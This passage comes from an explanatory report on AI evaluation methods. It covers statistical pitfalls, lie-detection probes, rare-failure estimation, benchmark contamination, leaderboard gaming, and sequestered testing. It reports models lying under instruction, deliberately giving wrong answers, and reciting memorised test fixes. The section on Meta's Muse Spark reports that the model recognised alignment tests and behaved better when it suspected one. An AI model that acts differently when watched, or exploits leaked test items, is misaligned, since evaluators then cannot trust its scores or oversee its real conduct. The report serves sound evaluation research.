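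Counting repeated runs of the same question as independent trials can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 questions ten times, and the model always gets the same 83 right and the same 17 wrong. The repeats add nothing to what the evaluator knows about other questions, so the interval should still be 74% to 89%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would shrink it to between 81% and 85%. Repeats help when a model's answers vary, because they show how reliably it handles each question.

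Goyal and colleagues ran each lie-detection experiment 64 times, pairing each of eight draws of the data with each of eight random starting points for the detector. They calculated their confidence intervals from the eight draws. Treating all 64 runs as independent would typically have made the intervals less than half as wide.

### Choosing or stopping after seeing results

An evaluator can bias a score by deciding when to stop based on the results so far. If a model gets half of all questions right and the evaluator always asks 99, the score will be above 50% half the time. If the evaluator instead stops as soon as the score rises above 50%, and otherwise continues to 99, it will report a score above 50% about 92% of the time. Half of all tests would stop after one question, with a score of 100%.

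Restarting a test has a similar effect. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the evaluator finds a reason to discard each run that contains a failure and start again, the chance of getting at least one failure-free run in ten attempts is 40%. The evaluator may do this in good faith, since a crashed tool or an ambiguous prompt often looks like a good reason to exclude a result, but people look much harder for such reasons after a failure than after a success.

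Reporting the best of several runs also raises a score. Goyal and colleagues show the best of 64 runs in their contour charts and the average in their line charts. For a detector that saw only the text of Mistral's replies, the average score was 0.777 and the best was 0.806, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They label both clearly, but an auditor who gets one attempt should expect a score closer to the average.

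Evaluators can prevent most of this bias by fixing, before the first run, the number of items, the reasons for excluding a result and the stopping rule. Those who need the option to stop early can use sequential methods from medical trials, which widen the confidence interval to account for each look at the data. Forecasts also need to be fixed in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI's researchers fixed their predictions of GPT-5.4's failure rates before they could see any data from its real use.

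### How much data, access and compute an audit needs

An evaluator may sometimes learn more by seeing inside the model, or by analysing the same answers with more computing power, than by asking for more items. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each of these resources can replace the others. For every task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the number of queries, how much of the model's internal activity the probe could see, and the size of the probe, their measure of compute. They then scored each combination on cases the probe had not seen.

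| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must find out | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 for each language model |
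| Access | Prediction, then the raw score behind it, then three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, then word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. In each task, the researchers revealed the layers nearest the output first.

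#### Fairness and manipulation

For the fairness task, data and compute mattered most. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, where a gap of 1 would mean that the classifier always output yes for one group and no for the other. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. If the auditor simply subtracts one group's observed yes rate from the other's, and the classifier outputs yes about half the time, the standard error of the gap is 50 percentage points with two queries per group and 10 points with 50.

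The manipulation task gave almost the opposite result. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised that chance by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little.

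These figures depend on how cleverly the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues swapped in the answer to a similar input that the model had classified the other way with about the same confidence. When they ignored confidence and used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly. A developer who also faked the hidden layers would be harder to catch than either version suggests.

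#### Lies

On the language models, the biggest gain came from giving the probe access to one hidden layer, which raised the detection score by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 conversations to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers, but only about 0.06 with them. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

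How well data could substitute for access varied by model. With only the reply text, detection scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing access. A regulator that set its access rules after testing only Gemma might therefore give auditors of other models too little access.

The probes were trained on conversations in which a system prompt had told the model to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and 3,000 conversations, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. When a model deliberately gave a wrong multiple-choice answer to a user who had said they wanted to cause harm, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. Collecting more of the familiar lies often made performance on the new ones slightly worse. Drawing a larger sample makes an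 estimate more precise for the kinds of case in the pool, but doesn't make up for kinds the pool lacks.

#### How far the results apply

The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers that take five numbers as input and were trained on artificial data. The fairness probe also learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps were known. An auditor of one company's model would have no such collection, so the finding that 100 queries are enough to catch manipulation shouldn't become a rule for auditing commercial systems.

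The lie-detection task used large models, but its short conversations came from an existing dataset, not live use. The data was also less varied than the number of conversations implies, because each model had only about 300 training statements. The researchers had used all of them by 3,000 conversations, so the last additions were mostly repeats. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, matched the best probes almost everywhere, and the small benefit from compute may partly reflect an easy task. Other auditing methods could do better with the same resources. The pattern is therefore more useful than the numbers, and an evaluator should check whether the answers it can see contain the information it needs before asking for more queries.

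### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare to find by random sampling but common enough to matter once millions of people use a model. Researchers have tried to estimate how often these failures happen by taking larger samples of realistic use, by making failures more likely and then correcting for that, and by extrapolating from less rare cases.

#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI based its GPT-5.4 forecasts on deployment simulation, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write another. They then look for unfamiliar problems in the new replies and count known ones. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the share of new replies with a given problem is a direct forecast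 of its rate after release. The researchers tested the method on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* got the direction of change right 92% of the time for problems whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last, though a forecast can get the direction right and the size of the change badly wrong. By the rule of three, even a million conversations without a failure would leave an upper bound of three failures per million. Outside evaluators would usually have to replay public conversations, which may not resemble the product's current use.

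#### Making failures more likely

A model may answer a prompt safely thousands of times before giving a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000. Some of that rise could come from errors by the model that graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would still be counted as having produced a harmful one.

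Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, sampled answers from this altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a harmful answer might have a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original and a 1 in 10 chance under the altered version. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 would be harmful, and each would count as one-thousandth of a failure, giving 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would usually contain no harmful ones. In the researchers' tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

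An accurate rate for one prompt may be a poor estimate of the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better to test many wordings of a request than to measure one very precisely.

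This kind of importance sampling requires the model's weights, which commercial developers rarely give to outsiders. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so evaluators don't have to build an unsafe version. The method pauses partway through the model's answers and moves more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. But it identifies those answers from the model's internal activity, so it also needs more than ordinary API access.

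#### Working from outside the model

Eshra and colleagues' method requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It uses a separate model to define a reproducible set of random prompts, then raises the severity threshold in steps. Suppose evaluators keep the worst tenth of the replies, explore prompts similar to the ones that caused them, and again keep the worst tenth. If 30% of the next group is severe enough to count as a failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Each step measures a fairly common event, so the method can work with as few as 200 queries.

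Eshra and colleagues tested the method on ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for extremely long answers and, in the open models, endless repetition. Software can easily measure both on a scale, as the method requires. Grading how close a safe answer came to being dangerous would be harder. The prompts are strings of words that a formula produced, not things people would ask, and changing the model that defines them changes the estimated rate. The researchers therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often failures happen in use.

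Evaluators also have to decide whether underestimating or overestimating a failure rate would be worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and misdirect auditors. If the true rate is one in a thousand, an estimate of one in a million is off by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it could lead a developer to release a model that fails a thousand times more often than expected.

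#### Extrapolating to more users

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small test set is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest to forecast what will happen across far more queries. The worst case gets worse as the number of queries grows. If one query in a thousand is especially dangerous, a test of 100 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while a day with 10,000 queries is almost certain to include one.

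Angell and colleagues found that such forecasts worked well on their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. But they apparently split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both groups. Predicting results for new wordings of a request already in the sample is easier than predicting them for new requests.

These forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and that the test set includes enough risky ones to show the pattern. The 2025 forecasting paper suggests building test sets from past use or small trial releases, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. An outside evaluator could do that only if the developer kept supplying data after release.

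## How a known test gets optimised against

Once developers know a test, they can raise the score faster than the skill it is meant to measure, often without meaning to. Test questions spread across the web and end up in training data, and a company with several finished versions of a model tends to release the one that scores best.

This can happen in at least seven ways. Keeping the test items secret blocks the methods that require access to them, but others require only a description of the test, or just a score.

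| Route | What the developer must know or have | Does hiding the items stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Nothing, since the items are already in the text it collects | Yes, if they never appear online or in logs that feed training |
| Deliberate training on items | The items, through publication, a leak or logged requests | Yes, unless the developer can log them during testing |
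| Training on lookalikes | Some examples, or other items from the same source | Partly |
| Training for the type of task | The subject and format of the test | No |
| Choosing the best of many submitted versions | Each version's score | No |
| Submitting a version unlike the released one | What the graders tend to reward | No |
| Evaluation awareness | Nothing, since it is the model that recognises the test | Partly |

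### Leaked items

Developers train models on trillions of words, many of them from the web, so a published benchmark can get into the training data by accident. A developer could also add it on purpose. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because they can't inspect the data.

Suppose a model can truly answer 60% of the questions in a test. If 30% of the questions leaked into its training data, and it now gets 95% of those right, its score becomes:

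0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 28.5% + 42% = 70.5%

The leak inflates the score by 10.5 percentage points, which is the leaked share (30%) multiplied by the improvement on leaked questions (35 points). A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 1.5 points from the same leak, because it could already answer most of the questions. Contamination therefore inflates weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

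A leak can leave the ranking unchanged. If two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% both trained on the leaked questions, they would score 70.5% and 84.5%, which narrows the better model's lead from 20 points to 14. But if only the weaker model had seen the questions, it would outscore any unexposed model with a true accuracy below 70.5%.

Evaluators rarely know how many questions leaked or how much each leak helped. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a test in which GPT-4 filled in masked answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time. Both figures suggest exposure, but evaluators can't convert either into points on a score. Text that overlaps with a question may not include the answer, and a model can sometimes guess a missing option from the others.

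Comparing old questions with new ones gives more direct evidence. Truong and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. This split is very unlikely to be luck, even with so few problems. But newer problems could also be harder, so a fair comparison needs old and new questions of similar difficulty.

### Old and fresh arithmetic questions

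Researchers at Scale AI made such a comparison using GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), describes GSM1k, a new set that people wrote to resemble GSM8k without help from any language model. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. After further checks, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

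They also tested whether the two sets matched. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People in another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. So a newer model that did much worse on the new problems had probably benefited from exposure to the old ones.

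Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test questions tended to have larger drops. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised questions probably explain only part of the drop. Training on similar problems could explain some of the rest.

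The strongest models may have done well on the new set because their developers had removed test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The second explanation is also plausible because a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from having seen some of them.

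The inflated scores still reflected some real ability. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size. Mistral's models also remained among the strongest open ones on the new problems. Someone choosing between leading models in 2024 would have lost little by relying on GSM8k. The risk was greater for someone choosing among lesser-known models, because Zhang and colleagues found that many of those near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

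This reassuring result comes from a test on which the best models already had reported scores above 95%. A leak could raise their scores more on harder tests, where they still fail many items.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of these harder tests, consists of 500 programming problems. For more than a year, most leading developers reported their models' scores on it. Each problem is based on a real fault that a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and its repair has to pass software checks that it can't see. The original faults, fixes and checks are all public because the projects are open source.

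OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

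They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description never mentioned. A capable programmer could therefore write a working fix and still fail the checks.

The share of faulty problems across the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 tended to fail. But even if all 362 unaudited problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score was only about three points below that, so further gains could easily have come from knowing what the faulty checks required.

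OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the problem description. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software project, had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems using memorised details like this, memorisation raised its score by 6.2 percentage points, but it may have guessed some of them.

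To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the original fix and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. A judge model graded the replies, and in cases of strong contamination another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or fixes. Gemini reproduced details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

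The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the test, but weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published striking examples but no count of contaminated problems for each model. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not use that memory when asked to repair the code. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

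OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. The Decoder points out that contamination can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones, so OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call for the benchmark to be retired. That is a reason to have an independent group repeat the audit, though OpenAI did include its own model among the contaminated ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning method had found fewer and milder cases. It has since examined SWE-bench Pro too, and reports that leading models' scores on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rise that fast could come from better programming, training aimed at the benchmark, or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

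### Training on lookalikes

A developer that never sees a test's items can still train on similar ones. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena, has no fixed list of questions, which should make it hard to prepare for. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a rating for each model.

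But visitors often ask the same things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer whose models take part receives the prompts sent to them, so it can use one month's prompts to predict some of the next month's. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

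To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. Each copy trained for the same number of steps, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of its training data. The researchers then gave each copy 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test built from difficult Arena prompts, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

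| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its MMLU score dropped slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training fitted the model to Arena-style prompts without improving it in general.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a machine judge, so the result doesn't show that a developer would gain as much from real voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on prompts from the same source as a test can greatly raise the score on that test.

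It is less clear how much of the gain was real. MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so it could easily miss a real improvement in answering open-ended requests. Because visitors often repeat prompts, the training data may also have included some ArenaHard prompts or near copies of them. Part of the gain could then come from ordinary contamination.

### Training for the type of task

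A developer can optimise against a test knowing only what kind of task it contains. If an evaluator announced that models would have to repair faults in Python programs but kept every program secret, the developer could still train its model on thousands of other Python faults. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to hide the subject of the test, and then nobody could interpret the result.

This kind of preparation is often welcome. A model that has become better at repairing all Python programs has improved, and readers are misled only if they take the score as a measure of programming in general. When evaluators expose a dangerous or unfair fault, they publish the finding partly so that the company will fix it.

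Audits of commercial face-analysis software show how this can work. *Gender Shades* tested products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, including Microsoft's, and a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, included Amazon's. The products tended to make the most mistakes on women with darker skin. After the audits, Microsoft and Amazon both released new versions that they said were improved.

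Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, checked the products again in October 2019 with different photographs. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups (women and men with darker or lighter skin), and used 20 photographs of each. They also included a third company, Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered.

The gap in gender classification accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. With 400 photographs in each group, that is one photograph for Microsoft, two for Amazon and about 76 for Clarifai. The photographs were not those of the original audit, so Microsoft and Amazon had apparently improved at the task itself and hadn't just fitted their products to the old test images. But the photographs were of celebrities, who may be an easy case because their pictures are common on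 the web. Microsoft's product could name the person in 98.69% of the photographs, so the gaps may be larger for people who aren't famous.

The products did much worse at estimating age. The gap between the best and worst groups was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, even though an estimate within eight years counted as correct. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicise.

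The age results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The researchers had no age results from before the first audits, so they couldn't tell whether the age gaps had stayed the same while the gender gaps shrank. Age is also a harder task, and Amazon was correct on only 58.40% of photographs. Clarifai, which had faced no public audit, had the smallest age gap of the three, at 11.21 points.

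Raji and colleagues worry more broadly about what audits lead companies to ignore. The earlier audits compared groups by skin type and by two genders, which gave companies a reason to work on those differences and not on others. One neglected problem they mention is that face-analysis software had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. They also doubt that guessing gender is a task worth perfecting, since the software excludes non-binary people even when it works as intended. An auditor that publishes which tasks and groups it will test influences what a company works on, and the company may then put less effort into problems the auditor didn't think of.

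### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If they can test every version privately and publish only the best result, they can raise the reported score without knowing any of the test items.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unnamed model versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March, and academic groups had none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

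If the versions differ in quality, testing them helps the developer find a good one. But part of the top score will usually be luck, as it is when an evaluator reports the best of several runs.

#### How large the advantage is

The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose versions had an average rating of 1200. The paper's main text says testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although the summary of the same section still says about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena rejects the larger figure, saying the simulation's result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. By its own analysis, a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points.

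*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena's position, explains much of the difference. It argues that the simulation mixed real differences between versions with luck in the voting, and that only luck makes a score misleading. LMArena therefore simulated versions that were all equally good.

A rough calculation gives a result close to LMArena's figure of 11 points. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions will, on average, score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. An advantage of this size is small. A model rated 11 points above another should win about 52% of the votes between them, compared with about 57% for a 50-point lead.

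Luck affects a rating more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena twice without telling LMArena. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But a developer who may publish the higher rating benefits from that noise. With margins that wide, picking the higher-rated of two identical versions would add about 6 points on average.

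When the researchers submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, the versions received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be luck. LMArena doesn't object to the rest of the gap, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

#### Whether it is fair

LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these gradually correct a score that began too high. It has also promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 fresh votes.

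Fresh votes don't correct for a company's choice of which version to release, though. A company that tests 27 versions can release the one Arena visitors like most, even if another version is better at work they seldom ask about. A rival that submits one version has no such choice, so the ranking partly reflects how many attempts each company made. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine before release. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew about the option.

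The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response skipped over the question of companies submitting dozens of models and publishing only the best score. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena depends on its reputation. But the number of versions each company tested is a recorded fact, and LMArena could publish it next to the score so that readers could judge the advantage.

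### Submitting a different version

Llama 4 also led to a dispute about whether the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement that Willison reproduces. The version the public could download was different.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the rating. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and that LMArena was changing its own policies as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark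 rankings*.

Meta's announcement used the word "experimental", so the company hadn't completely concealed the difference. But a buyer who saw the rating next to the name Llama 4 Maverick would reasonably have expected it to apply to the product. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

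Keeping the questions secret would not have helped here, because Meta only had to know what kind of answer voters like. An evaluator can address this by checking that the version it tested is the one released, or by repeating the test on the released version.

### Models that recognise a test

In all of these cases the developer does something to raise the score, or at least fails to keep the test out of its training data. With evaluation awareness, the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is probably being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour. Recognising a test doesn't make a model able to solve a hard equation, but it can lead the model to be more honest than it would be outside the test.

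Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found more evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. The model called scenarios "alignment tests", mentioned Apollo by name, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested. Meta then used another AI model to read Muse Spark's written reasoning in Meta's own evaluations and flag any sign that it suspected a test, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

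Muse Spark stated a suspicion that it was being tested in an average of 17.6% of runs on publicly available benchmarks, compared with 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had never discussed in public. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or that the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic.

The subject of the tests may also explain some of the gap. Two of the six public results come from versions of DeceptionBench, which is designed to get models to lie, and Muse Spark was suspicious in almost 36% of runs on each. The three internal tests were about flattery and understanding what users want, and their prompts may look less like a trap. Without the two DeceptionBench results, the public average falls to 8.6%, still about nine times the internal average. Publication may well matter, but to measure its effect, Meta would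 need to compare public and private tests on the same subject.

#### Whether awareness changed the results

Meta compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't. Meta found statistically significant differences on three of its 20 alignment evaluations, and on all three the model did better when it voiced suspicion.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Suspicious runs | Other runs | Share of runs with suspicion |
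|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 82% | 57% | 8.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Making up the contents of an absent image | 14% | 32% | 7.0% |
| IHEval | Following the right instruction when several conflict | 87% | 82% | 6.8% |

The effect on the overall scores was small, because the model voiced no suspicion in most runs. If suspicion caused the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it raised the model's score there by about 2 percentage points. On the same assumption, it improved the results on the other two evaluations by about 1.3 and 0.3 points.

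Suspicion may not have caused even that much. When a question is obviously unanswerable, it is easier for the model both to spot the test and to decline to answer. Meta warns about such confounding factors and calls the analysis preliminary. On DeceptionBench, where the model was most often suspicious, it very rarely deceived, whether or not it mentioned a test.

The true effect could also be larger, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Meta treats its figures as a lower bound on awareness for this reason. In its tests of dangerous capabilities, Meta found that the model almost never wrote that it recognised a test, and concluded that test awareness had not affected the decision to release the model. That conclusion depends on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what influenced its behaviour.

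Keeping test items private probably reduces this kind of awareness, but Apollo's results suggest it isn't enough. The scenarios Muse Spark recognised so often belonged to Apollo's internal test suite. A model trained on public descriptions of an evaluator's work may recognise the style of the evaluator's tests without having been trained on any of the items.

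## How evaluators keep test inputs hidden and replace them

Hidden test items protect a test only if running it doesn't reveal them. To run it, either the developer sends its model to the evaluator or the evaluator sends its items to the developer. Evaluators who can't keep items hidden for long can instead replace them regularly or draw a different secret sample from a large pool each time. All of these arrangements leak some information. Even an evaluator that never reveals an item gives developers some information whenever it reports a score.

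### Running the model on the evaluator's computers

The most secure arrangement is sequestration, in which the system runs on hidden items in an environment the evaluator controls. NIST has tested face recognition software this way for many years. A company sends NIST its compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the company never receives. NIST then publishes the error rates, but the company doesn't learn which faces its software got wrong.

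In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a similar programme for other kinds of AI. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), a data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them in order of arrival. It then publishes each model's scores under the model's name, with a measure of their uncertainty. The data provider learns how well the models handle its problem, and developers learn how their models compare with rivals' on data that none of them should have trained on.

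AITE opened with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first tests as controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons (641 trials), checking human genome data (10,000 trials) and recognizing public safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that with so few datasets, nobody should expect a model's results to carry over to new data or tasks.

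Sequestration keeps the test items away from developers, but information can still leak. The data provider has its own copy of the dataset and could share it. Developers also learn from their scores, especially if they submit many versions of a model. NIST at least posts results for every submitted system, so a company can't test dozens of versions and publish only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

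Developers give up more under sequestration than under any other arrangement, because they have to hand over the model itself. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. That may not satisfy a company whose business depends on keeping its weights private. Since participation is voluntary, AITE could end up testing mainly open models. Wohnig and colleagues propose running every model in one sealed environment that logs all inputs and outputs, which would meet the same reluctance from developers. Secure computing may eventually solve this problem, because it can hide the model from the evaluator and the test items from the developer.

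### Sending hidden items to the developer's servers

Many leading models run only on servers that their developers control, so evaluators have to send their test items to those servers. ARC Prize, a non-profit, does this with its ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize divides its puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets, and tests leading models on the semi-private ones.

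*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed live scores on the semi-private tasks and planned to report results on the private tasks only once, after entries closed. A commercial model that runs on its developer's servers can't be tested on the private tasks, because sending them to the model would make them semi-private.

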